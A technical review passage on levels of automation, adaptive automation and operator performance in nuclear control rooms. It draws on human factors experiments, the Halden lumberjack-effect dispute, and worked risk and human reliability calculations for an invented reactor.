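| Modes | Normal and emergency, with different rules for selecting procedures | The same two, with a list in each of the equipment it may operate |
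| Levels | Shared operation | Operation by consent |
| Adaptability | Fixed, because the operator always acts | Variable, because the operator can take back control of individual steps |
| Reliability | How often it recommends a wrong step or misses a necessary one | Also how often it sends a wrong command or fails to notice a stuck valve |

The five levels have no separate category for advice, so the advisory version falls under shared operation, along with systems that do far more. In 2000, an NRC-sponsored study of computer-based procedures, which O'Hara and Higgins summarise, used a finer scheme. It divided procedure work into 15 functions, such as checking whether a step is complete, selecting the next procedure and controlling equipment. A designer could make each function manual, advisory, shared or automatic. Under that scheme, the two versions could match on most functions and differ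 on the control of equipment.

"Consent" also leaves open how much work each approval covers, so a usable specification has to state it. In the example that O'Hara and colleagues give, the system executes a predefined sequence of steps and then stops for the operator. If that sequence closes six valves, the operator approves all six movements at once and has less opportunity to catch a mistake halfway through than if each valve needed its own approval.

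### Automation that changes its share of the work

In adaptive automation, the machine's share of the work changes during operation. The aim is to give operators more help when overloaded and more to do when they risk losing track of the plant. O'Hara and Higgins call each division of responsibilities a configuration. Moving between configurations can change the level of automation, the tasks the machine performs, or both.

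Something has to trigger the change. The simplest trigger is an operator's command. Others are:

- the operator's performance, such as a score that falls below a preset threshold or a step that nobody has performed;
- the operator's condition, such as workload or fatigue, which a system might estimate from brain activity or eye movements;
- the state of the plant or a particular event, such as a reactor trip, which can stand in for a sudden increase in the number of tasks facing the crew.

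The drawback of a performance trigger is that help arrives only after the crew's performance has declined. Physiological measurements might give earlier warning, but they change quickly and other physical activity interferes with them. O'Hara and Higgins consider it uncertain whether such measurements would work in a real control room. Some researchers favour combining triggers so that one can compensate for another's weaknesses, but the supporting evidence is limited and doesn't show which combination to choose.

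Some researchers call automation "adaptable" if the operator changes the configuration and "adaptive" if the system does. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both. Operators generally prefer to be in command, but then they have to request help when they have the least time to do it. If the system decides, they have no extra work but may not expect the change.

Authority can also be divided. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished two situations in which automation might warn the operator or take over. The operator may fail to take a necessary action, such as isolating the damaged generator, or may take a wrong one, such as starting to isolate an intact generator. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that operators may accept a takeover when they have failed to act, but be reluctant to let a machine prevent something they want to do. That reluctance is reasonable if the operator has information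 the sensors don't provide, such as that a repair crew is about to return a pump to service.

The nuclear industry has little experience with systems whose level of automation can change. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system for normal operations that lets operators work by hand, receive guidance or have the system act. It reverts to manual after a reactor or turbine trip. Électricité de France built a prototype called FITNESS that let operators choose how many procedure steps to automate, but nobody published an empirical evaluation of it. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor designer NuScale in 2016, its engineers planned to automatically silence a reactor's alarms after a trip and rearrange the large overview display to suit the event.

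O'Hara and Higgins describe all the nuclear systems as operator-commanded, but that doesn't quite fit their own categories, because a trip triggers the return to manual control at General Electric's reactor and the display changes at NuScale's. The boundary of the concept is also unclear. They exclude the ordinary switch between automatic and manual control because operators don't usually base that decision on their own workload, but they include General Electric's three-way choice.

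### How adaptive automation fails

An unexpected change can interrupt a task, and the operator then has to work out what the automation is doing. Notifying the operator helps, but the notification is also an interruption.

Automation that switches at a single threshold can oscillate. For example, a system might add help whenever a workload score rises above 70 and withdraw it whenever the score falls below 70. If the score hovered around 70, the same task would pass back and forth between the operator and the system every few seconds. O'Hara and Higgins suggest borrowing from methods for "chattering" alarms, which turn on and off as a reading drifts across a limit. A designer could add help above 70 and remove it only below 50, or require each configuration to last for a minimum time. Either remedy makes the automation slower to respond to a real change, and the research provides no figure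 for how long a configuration should last.

Unclear responsibility is the most dangerous of the three, because a task can end up with nobody performing it. Something similar happened on Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers. The pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in a "hold" mode, so neither they nor the automation was controlling the airspeed. Strictly, this was mode confusion rather than a failure of adaptive automation, but adaptive automation creates more occasions for the same mistake, especially if it has many configurations. Studies of aircraft flight management systems have found that pilots struggle to keep track of many modes.

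### What the NRC's guidance leaves out

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked whether the NRC's existing guidance was enough for its reviewers to assess adaptive automation. They compared its features with NUREG-0711 and with NUREG-0700, which covers the finished interface.

The guidance on monitoring was largely adequate. Reviewers can already ask whether operators will know who is responsible for what, when a change is coming, why it is happening and when it has happened. Of 13 guidelines on evaluation and validation, eight needed no change, three needed improvement and two were insufficient.

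The gaps were mostly in the features that make automation adaptive. Two of the four relevant guidelines on function allocation were insufficient because they assume that roles stay fixed. NUREG-0700 recommends defining the roles in each configuration beforehand, but its main guidance doesn't cover how many configurations to allow, how long each should last, which triggers suit which uses, or where to set the thresholds. It covers controls for requesting a change but not for overriding one that the operator didn't request, which is a serious omission because such changes can surprise the operator.

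Higgins and colleagues also wanted validation tests to measure teamwork and known problems such as the loss of manual skills. They suggest that, until better guidance exists, reviewers adapt the existing criteria, apply general human factors principles and rely on the applicant's tests. In 2025, Dickerson and colleagues still cited these gaps as a reason to update the guidance.

### Automated and autonomous

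Designers of small reactors increasingly call them autonomous, a word with several meanings. At the highest of the five levels above, "autonomous operation", operators still monitor the system. By contrast, the NRC's 2026 guidance on scaling its reviews describes reactors in a "fully autonomous mode" that may need little or no human monitoring, control or intervention.

*Cyber Threat Assessment Methodology for Autonomous and Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors*, a conference presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, defines an autonomous reactor as one that operates without human interaction for a set period, and a remote reactor as one that operates with human interaction from a separate physical location. A reactor controlled by hand from another city would therefore be remote but not autonomous. Setting a period lets a regulator ask what happens during that time and who takes charge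 afterwards.

These uses suggest a working distinction in which "automated" describes a task that a machine performs and "autonomous" describes a plant that can run for some time without people. Today's large reactors have automatic trips but are not autonomous. A plant could also run unattended without especially sophisticated automation. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021) quotes Sandia National Laboratories' observation that a very small reactor with passive safety systems would need no significant intervention by people or automation to stay safe. Control engineers, however, often reserve "autonomous" for systems that can diagnose an unexpected fault and revise their plans.

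Recent regulatory research describes autonomy as a range. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, written with the NRC, surveys public information about designs that may be "highly automated, near autonomous, or fully autonomous" and begins to identify the human factors questions they raise. Recommendations on guidance may follow in later reports. Oak Ridge National Laboratory similarly warns against treating autonomous control as a single feature that a designer can add.

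The NRC's letter on autonomous operations, RIL 2026-02, describes the topic and assesses what technical basis the agency needs. The companion letter on remote operations, RIL 2026-01, goes further and recommends guidance. For now, an applicant who describes a reactor as autonomous should state which tasks need no people, for how long and under what conditions.

### Whether levels help a designer choose

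The main objection to all of these scales is that they describe designs but don't help designers choose between them. A designer who knows the difference between consent and exception still doesn't know which is safer for closing a steam valve. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that designers lacked methods for deciding which combinations of dimensions were appropriate, and that function allocation did not provide them. With five levels for each of five generic tasks, one system has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible descriptions, not counting modes or adaptability. O'Hara and colleagues also noted that studies often vary the level of automation and the type of task together, which makes it hard to tell which affected the operators.

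Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way to choose the level of automation for each stage. Designers first ask how a given level at that stage affects human performance, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order is sensible, but the answers have to come from evidence about operators, not from the scale.

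The case for levels as a shared language is stronger. O'Hara and colleagues wanted their dimensions to help reviewers organise guidance and request information, which a framework can do without identifying the best design. NUREG-0700 now has separate guidelines for shared operation, consent and exception. Higgins and colleagues found specific gaps in the guidance on adaptive automation by checking it against a list of named features, such as triggers and configurations. A shared language also helps researchers, as in Idaho National Laboratory's Human-Automation Collaboration project, which studied how reliability, processes and modes affect operators' use of automation and their awareness of the plant.

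People who share a language can still misunderstand each other if they use only part of it, as the two readings of "consent" show. Two teams that agree on the label may still need to compare the dimensions one by one, and a single step of a real procedure is a good place to start.

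## What experiments show about operators working with automation

A designer can use a scale of automation to specify that a control system will close a steam valve once an operator consents, but the scale doesn't predict whether the operator will notice that the system has picked the wrong generator. Researchers study this by having automation fail while people are using it, or by having people do the same job with more and less automation and comparing the results.

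Much of this research tests an argument that Bainbridge (1983) made about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but then rely on those same operators to take over when the automation can't handle a situation. She hypothesized that good automation leaves operators poorly prepared to do this, because people learn to run a plant by running it, and the better the automation works, the less practice they get. She supported this with reasoning and earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own.

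### Five ways in which operators fail

Complacency means watching automation less closely because it has worked well for a long time. Limited attention is part of the cause. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

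Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of checking it or seeking other evidence. It leads operators to miss a necessary action or take a wrong one. In a tube rupture, the crew might do nothing because the diagnostic system has raised no alarm, or might isolate an intact steam generator because the system named it. Before the term was coined, Bainbridge explained why checking is so hard. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can't repeat its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Too much checking can also hurt performance. In a 1980 study she cites, operators did worse overall with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

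Loss of situation awareness has a different cause. An operator who controls a plant by hand gradually builds up predictions and partly made decisions about it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation starts without it. Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank is leaking and a controller keeps refilling it, the level looks normal until the controller reaches its limit, and by then the crew may have little time to respond.

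Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another, as happened to the pilots of Asiana Flight 214 with their autothrottle. It happens because equipment behaves differently in each mode and can change mode without a command the operator remembers giving. Morrow and Hughes Green list it among the new sources of error in digital control rooms, along with acting on the wrong reactor unit and missing cues on crowded displays.

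Skill loss develops the most slowly of the five. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Without practice, operators lose this timing first, so a former expert may make the process oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the plant or their own control action is the cause. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. These losses matter more because the crew usually takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

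Bainbridge proposed remedies for several of these problems. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Automation should fail obviously rather than decline so gradually that the crew may miss it. She advised against staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She noted a final irony that the most successful automated plants, where people rarely intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

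### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the hypothesis by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it worked at a higher level or automated a later stage of the four that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had distinguished. They expected a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, in which more automation would improve performance while the automation worked and worsen it when the automation failed.

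Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, treating two outcomes as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

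A τ of +1 means that the outcome rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance on the main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
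| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

All five averages are in the expected direction, but only the first is strong. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which is defensible here because the team had made a prediction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values, leaving only the benefit for routine performance below the usual threshold of 0.05. The averages also measure how consistently performance changed, not how much it changed. An experiment in which operators took two seconds longer to recover counts the same as one in which they took two minutes longer, if both differences were significant.

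The drawbacks seemed to begin where automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In a tube rupture, this boundary lies between a display that identifies the leaking generator and a system that recommends isolating it. Across the six experiments that compared designs on both sides of the boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team attributed this pattern to people staying more aware of the situation when they choose their own actions. They therefore recommended that a crew that may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no intermediate degree of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

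The figure of −0.90 is striking, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both found a clear decline. With so few experiments, the boundary is a good hypothesis for a control room team to test but a weak basis for a design rule.

### Licensed crews at Halden

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments recruited anyone else, and that in one of these, military personnel performed a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little in these results to support predictions about complex workplaces.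 The four experiments could have provided very little support anyway, because only one, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after the automation failed. It found no effect.

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, has a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant rather than a single task. In the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed data from four of their own earlier studies to look for the lumberjack effect. Three of the four studies are directly relevant to this effect.

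In the 2009 study, automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, stepped in to deal with faults. The researchers searched for moments when a crew had lost track of events, using measures of awareness and performance, video, simulator logs, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed whenever the crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline had not occurred. However, the study had a different main purpose and lacked a matched set of less automated runs, so it could have revealed a severe problem but not a modest difference between designs.

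In a 2002 experiment, participants used automated procedures on FITNESS, the French simulator. O'Hara and Higgins knew of no published evaluation of that system, but the slides contain results. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014) and had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. One slide lists the participants as mostly engineers working alone, but a summary table lists them as licensed operators. With so few degrees of freedom, the sample must have been very small, so the three null results are weak evidence of no effect.

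The second experiment of 2002 caused the dispute. Licensed crews at Halden used a computer-based procedure system in four versions, from manual to highly automated, to test the plant's pressure relief system. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness, and asked the operators how well they had cooperated with the automation and whether they had felt out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning published the results in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload and performance during the failure did not change detectably.

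The slides give effect sizes as partial eta-squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for after excluding variation due to the other effects in the analysis.

| Measure | F(3,63) | Effect size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 2.68 | 0.30 | Better with more automation |
| Cooperation with the automation | 14.69 | 0.41 | Does not support the lumberjack effect |
| Operators' ratings of being out of the loop | 5.12 | 0.20 | Supports the lumberjack effect |

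The first effect size, 0.30, comes from a test for a steady upward trend across the four versions. If it were calculated from the overall F value, as the other two appear to be, it would be (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63), or about 0.11. The improvement in awareness is therefore less impressive than it looks in the table, and it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

### "No proper test"

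Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, replied within months in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the Halden experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives bad advice. At Halden, a valve failed while the procedure system kept working and helping the crew. More help from a working system could easily improve the crew's response to a broken valve.

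This is their most damaging criticism, and a change in how the data were classified supports it. Jamieson and Skraaning had listed the experiment's task result under routine performance in their earlier summaries, but in the published paper they treated it as performance during a failure and stated that they had no measure of routine performance. Without that measure, as Wickens and colleagues also objected, nobody can detect a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure.

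Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire that asked operators which plant parameters were most important at a given moment. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island probably knew that the position of their relief valve was important, but they did not know that it was open. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect and deserved more weight, and that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference in failure performance.

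In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion that designers of complex systems lack evidence for the lumberjack effect. On the experiment itself, Wickens and colleagues have the better argument, because a study in which the automation never fails can't show how crews cope when it does. But the evidence from licensed crews is still missing, so an owner who cites the meta-analysis to justify a particular level of automation in a reactor control room is extrapolating from studies done mainly with students.

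In the Halden experiment, a procedure system that was working correctly did not detectably worsen the crew's response to a fault in the plant.

### Students and missed aircraft conflicts

A more recent study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), tested the lumberjack effect more cleanly, though again with students. The researchers trained 204 undergraduates to direct simulated aircraft and keep them apart. For half, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and these students decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch.

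Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.46). They caught about as many of these conflicts as the other group. They also trusted their automation more (d = 0.95), although it failed just as often. Keeping people involved had a drawback, because the less automated group raised more false alarms (d = 0.63). Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, the proposed explanation for the delay.

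The experiment also tested possible triggers for adaptive automation. Every three minutes the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch the next conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. Surprisingly, students caught more of these conflicts when their trust rose. In the group's 2022 study of 102 students with the same higher degree of automation, students responded more slowly when their trust rose, by almost 10 seconds per point among the most trusting, and workload made no difference. A designer who had set an adaptive system's thresholds from the 2022 study would have had to change them after the new experiment.

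Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, chose a complex control task because earlier research had mostly used simple ones. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruption, and participants' performance varied least at the highest level. Balfe et al. still saw a case for an intermediate level, which might bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

Nuclear researchers are preparing similar comparisons. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2025 conference paper, describes the motive as mainly economic, because owners of advanced reactors need more automation to keep operating costs down. A testbed lets researchers vary the automation while keeping the plant the same, which was often not possible in the older Halden studies.

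### Showing the crew what the automation is doing

If people lose track of automation because they can't see it working, better displays might help. Designers call this transparency, but Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the word has two opposite meanings. In human factors it means that operators can observe the automation's goals, actions and limits, while in fields such as computer networking it means that users don't notice the technology. Skraaning and colleagues place MCAS, the automatic function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in the second group. Its developers designed it to work out of the pilots' sight.

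Skraaning and Jamieson tested the first kind of transparency with licensed crews in three full-scope simulator experiments (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). In two of them, the displays showed the activity of local automatic devices, such as controllers that regulate temperature or pressure, interlocks that block unsafe actions and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. The crews performed better with these displays. In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures and had dedicated displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

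The second and third experiments differed in both the kind of automation and how the displays presented it, so the result doesn't establish that transparency fails for more capable automation. There is a plausible reason it might, though. When a message reports that a controller has opened a valve, the operator can verify this by checking the flow through the pipe. If the message is that the automation will isolate generator B, the operator knows what will happen next but must still work out whether B is the right generator.

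Experiments in other fields have also had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes several studies in which people with more transparent systems were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Skraaning and colleagues found less convincing evidence in the experiments behind the best-known design model, which US military researchers developed for intelligent decision aids. Task performance improved in some experiments but not in others, effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Different teams also displayed different information under the same model, which makes their results hard to combine.

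An operator who receives advice from an AI system must judge when to follow it. The closest recent evidence comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), in which people used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. In one experiment, participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better than the others. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation brought no benefit. Explaining an aid during training may therefore help more than displaying its confidence, at least when the aid is right often enough to be worth following. If it were usually wrong, following it more would do harm.

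Modernisation can also change the physical form of the controls. At its Human Performance Test Facility, the NRC compared "hard panels", which have physical switches and meters, with a "glass top" simulator, which uses touchscreens, on ergonomics, workload and usability (RIL 2022-11). Morrow and Hughes Green say the agency uses the comparison to learn where digital systems improve performance and where they introduce weaknesses that designers must correct. Plant owners who replace analogue panels often add automation in the same project, so if operators then make more mistakes, either change could be responsible. Comparing the panels on their own helps to separate the two effects.

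### Students, professionals and scenarios

Researchers often use students because licensed operators are scarce. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a nuclear study from July 2026, recruited 23 male students with an average age of 19.7 because shifts and compulsory training make it hard to bring licensed operators into a laboratory. The paper acknowledges that professionals differ from students in fitness and in how their bodies respond to strain, which may limit how well a fatigue monitor developed on students would work in a plant.

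Studying students allowed Griffiths and colleagues to randomly assign 102 people to each group, so they could detect a moderate delay and attribute it to the automation. Their result is good evidence of a general human tendency, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a control room, where operators have years of training, work in crews and follow procedures. The students also saw their automation miss one conflict in five. Reactor operators may go years without seeing a comparable failure, which could make them much more complacent than students in a 90-minute experiment.

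Researchers can sometimes recruit professionals. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Full reactor crews are harder to assemble, because each one takes several operators and counts as a single observation of teamwork. Studies with licensed crews are much better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out. If one experienced crew misreads a display in a realistic scenario, that is enough to justify a closer look at the display. But if all eight crews in an experiment handle a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be 31%, because crews with that failure rate would all succeed in about one such experiment in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

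The choice of scenarios also limits what experiments can show. In a 1998 Halden experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula. A crew that did worse in a "high automation" scenario might have done so because the scenario was harder. Testing every version of the automation in the same scenario avoids this problem, but the result then applies with confidence only to that kind of event. For example, a crew that copes well with a stuck valve may still struggle with a tube rupture and conflicting instruments.

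These experiments provide almost no evidence about skill loss. The students had learned the task that same day, so they had no established skills to lose. The Halden crews had acquired their skills on conventional plants and used the highly automated version only in the simulator. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers would need to study crews trained from the start on highly automated reactors, but few such reactors exist.

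## Finding the human actions on which safety depends

Experiments show how operators can fail, but designers also need to know which failures could damage a particular plant. An operator who misreads a turbine display may only lose the owner money, but if nobody starts a cooling pump in time, the core may melt. In the sixth activity of NUREG-0711, applicants use two kinds of analysis to identify the important human actions, those on which safety depends.

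Deterministically credited actions are the human actions that a plant's deterministic safety analyses rely on. Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025), in *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, give two examples: bringing the assumed accident under control, and operating backup equipment after a shared fault has disabled the digital control system. If the analysis relies on the crew to isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube, that action is important however rare such ruptures are.

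Risk-important actions are identified using a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which also covers combinations of failures that the engineers didn't choose as design cases. An action can therefore be on the list from the PRA but not on the list from the design cases, or the reverse.

### How a risk model represents the crew

Analysts begin a PRA with events that disturb the plant, such as a loss of feedwater, and estimate how often each occurs. From each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. For each safeguard they draw a fault tree of the ways it could fail. For example, a backup pump may break, its power supply may be out for repair, or the crew may not start it. Analysts call the crew's omission a human failure event and give it a probability, as they do for the pump breaking. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities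 along one path through the event tree gives the frequency of that accident sequence. Adding up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency.

As an invented example, take a reactor in which a fault leaves the core without cooling once every 10,000 years, on average, unless the crew starts a backup pump. The crew fails to start it with probability h. All other accident sequences together damage the core 9 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, so

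core damage frequency = 9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ × h per year.

If h is 0.01, the crew's failures contribute 10⁻⁶ per year and the total is 10⁻⁵, or one damaged core in 100,000 years of operation.

### Estimating the chance that the crew fails

Human reliability analysis (HRA) supplies the value of h. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie, 2026), a report for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), describes the usual sequence. Analysts first define the problem, including the state of the plant and who has to do what. They then break the work into tasks, identify possible errors, represent these in the risk model and finally calculate a probability. Defining the problem is perhaps the most important step, because it limits every later step.

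SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005, shows how the calculation works. For the backup pump, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the action into diagnosis (realising that the core needs the pump) and execution (starting it). The method's starting probabilities of failure are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for execution.
2. Rate eight performance shaping factors for each part: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes.
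3. Multiply each starting probability by the numbers attached to the ratings. An ordinary rating counts as 1. For the interface, "good" counts as 0.5, "poor" as 10, and "missing or misleading" as 50. A correction keeps the result below 1 when several ratings are bad.
4. Add the two parts. With ordinary ratings throughout, the answer is 0.011, or roughly the 0.01 in the example.
5. Adjust for dependence if the crew has already failed at a related task, because the same misunderstanding may make them fail again. Under high dependence, a probability p becomes (1 + p)/2, so 0.01 rises to about 0.5.

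If the analyst rated the interface as poor for diagnosis, h would rise to about 0.1 and the core damage frequency would nearly double, to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The valve light at Three Mile Island would probably have been rated as misleading, and the factor of 50 for that rating would put the crew's chance of a wrong diagnosis at about one in two.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Human-System Interface Risk Analysis Based on Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis*, compared how four HRA methods treat the interface. SPAR-H uses one overall rating, while IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, lists specific faults, such as labels that don't match the written procedures, controls that give ambiguous feedback, and an unclear division of functions. They found two weaknesses in current practice. Analysts can judge whether an interface is good but cannot establish which of two digital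 designs is better. They also assume that the screens and software work perfectly while the operator is using them.

### Two measures of importance

Once h is in the model, analysts can measure how much the action matters. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that involves the action's failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the action always failed. If CDF(h) is the core damage frequency for a given value of h,

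Fussell-Vesely importance = [CDF(h) − CDF(0)] / CDF(h)

Risk achievement worth = CDF(1) / CDF(h)

For the invented reactor, Fussell-Vesely importance is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁵ = 0.10, so better training or displays for this action could remove at most 10% of the risk. Risk achievement worth is (1.09 × 10⁻⁴) / 10⁻⁵ = 10.9, so the risk would be almost eleven times as high if the crew never started the pump.

| Assumed h | Core damage frequency per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
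|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.011 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.92 | 1.0 |

The two measures move in opposite directions as the assumed probability of failure changes. An action that the crew almost never gets wrong has a low Fussell-Vesely importance, even if the plant depends on it heavily. Owners sometimes set an action's failure probability to 1 to avoid a detailed analysis, which gives the action the lowest possible risk achievement worth. NUREG-1764, the NRC's guidance on changes to human actions, warns the agency's reviewers not to dismiss such an action automatically, since it may still be important.

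### Automating the backup pump

Suppose that the owner of the invented reactor installs a system that starts the pump automatically and fails once in 1,000 demands. The crew now starts the pump only if the automation fails. They are out of practice and have less time, so they fail once in ten attempts. If the two failures are independent, the contribution to core damage falls from 10⁻⁶ to

10⁻⁴ × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸ per year,

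a hundredfold improvement.

They may not be independent, however. If the automation and the crew's display use the same sensor, a faulty reading can stop the automation from starting the pump and also persuade the crew that the core doesn't need it. If this shared fault is present in one demand out of 1,000, the contribution becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.001 + 0.001 × 0.1) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

The automatic design is still about nine times better than the manual one, but eleven times worse than first calculated. The sensor now accounts for about 90% of the remaining risk.

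Safety now depends less on the operators who start the pump and more on the people who calibrate and test the automation. The risk achievement worth of starting the pump by hand has fallen from 10.9 to 1.01, while that of the sensor is 12. A technician who calibrates the sensor wrongly could therefore raise the risk about as much as an operator who forgot the pump under the old design. If someone left the automation switched off after a test, the crew would be the only protection. Because they now fail ten times as often as before, the core damage frequency would then be 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice that of the original manual plant.

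There is little published evidence on how likely such shared faults are. Park and colleagues built a fault tree, with some details assumed, of three display systems that the crew of a Korean APR1400 reactor uses to decide whether to shut it down by hand. The safety-grade system, which supplies data to the other two, failed with a probability of 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the others with probabilities of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. The overall result of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ is close to the invented sensor's 0.001, but it seems to be the chance that at least one system fails, since it is the sum of the two larger numbers less the faults they share. The chance of losing all three at once is probably nearer to 10⁻⁴. With that value for the shared fault, the pump's contribution would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, still twice the figure for independent failures.

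Automation can also act when it shouldn't, which engineers call spurious actuation. It might start a pump, open a valve or shut down the reactor because of a false signal. In a PRA, a spurious actuation can be an initiating event, so the analyst has to add a new accident sequence as well as lower the frequency of the old one. Suppose each spurious start of the backup pump leads to core damage with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Automation with the shared sensor fault lowers the core damage frequency by 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year compared with the manual design. Spurious starts would outweigh that benefit if they occurred more than 0.089 times a year, or about once every 11 years.

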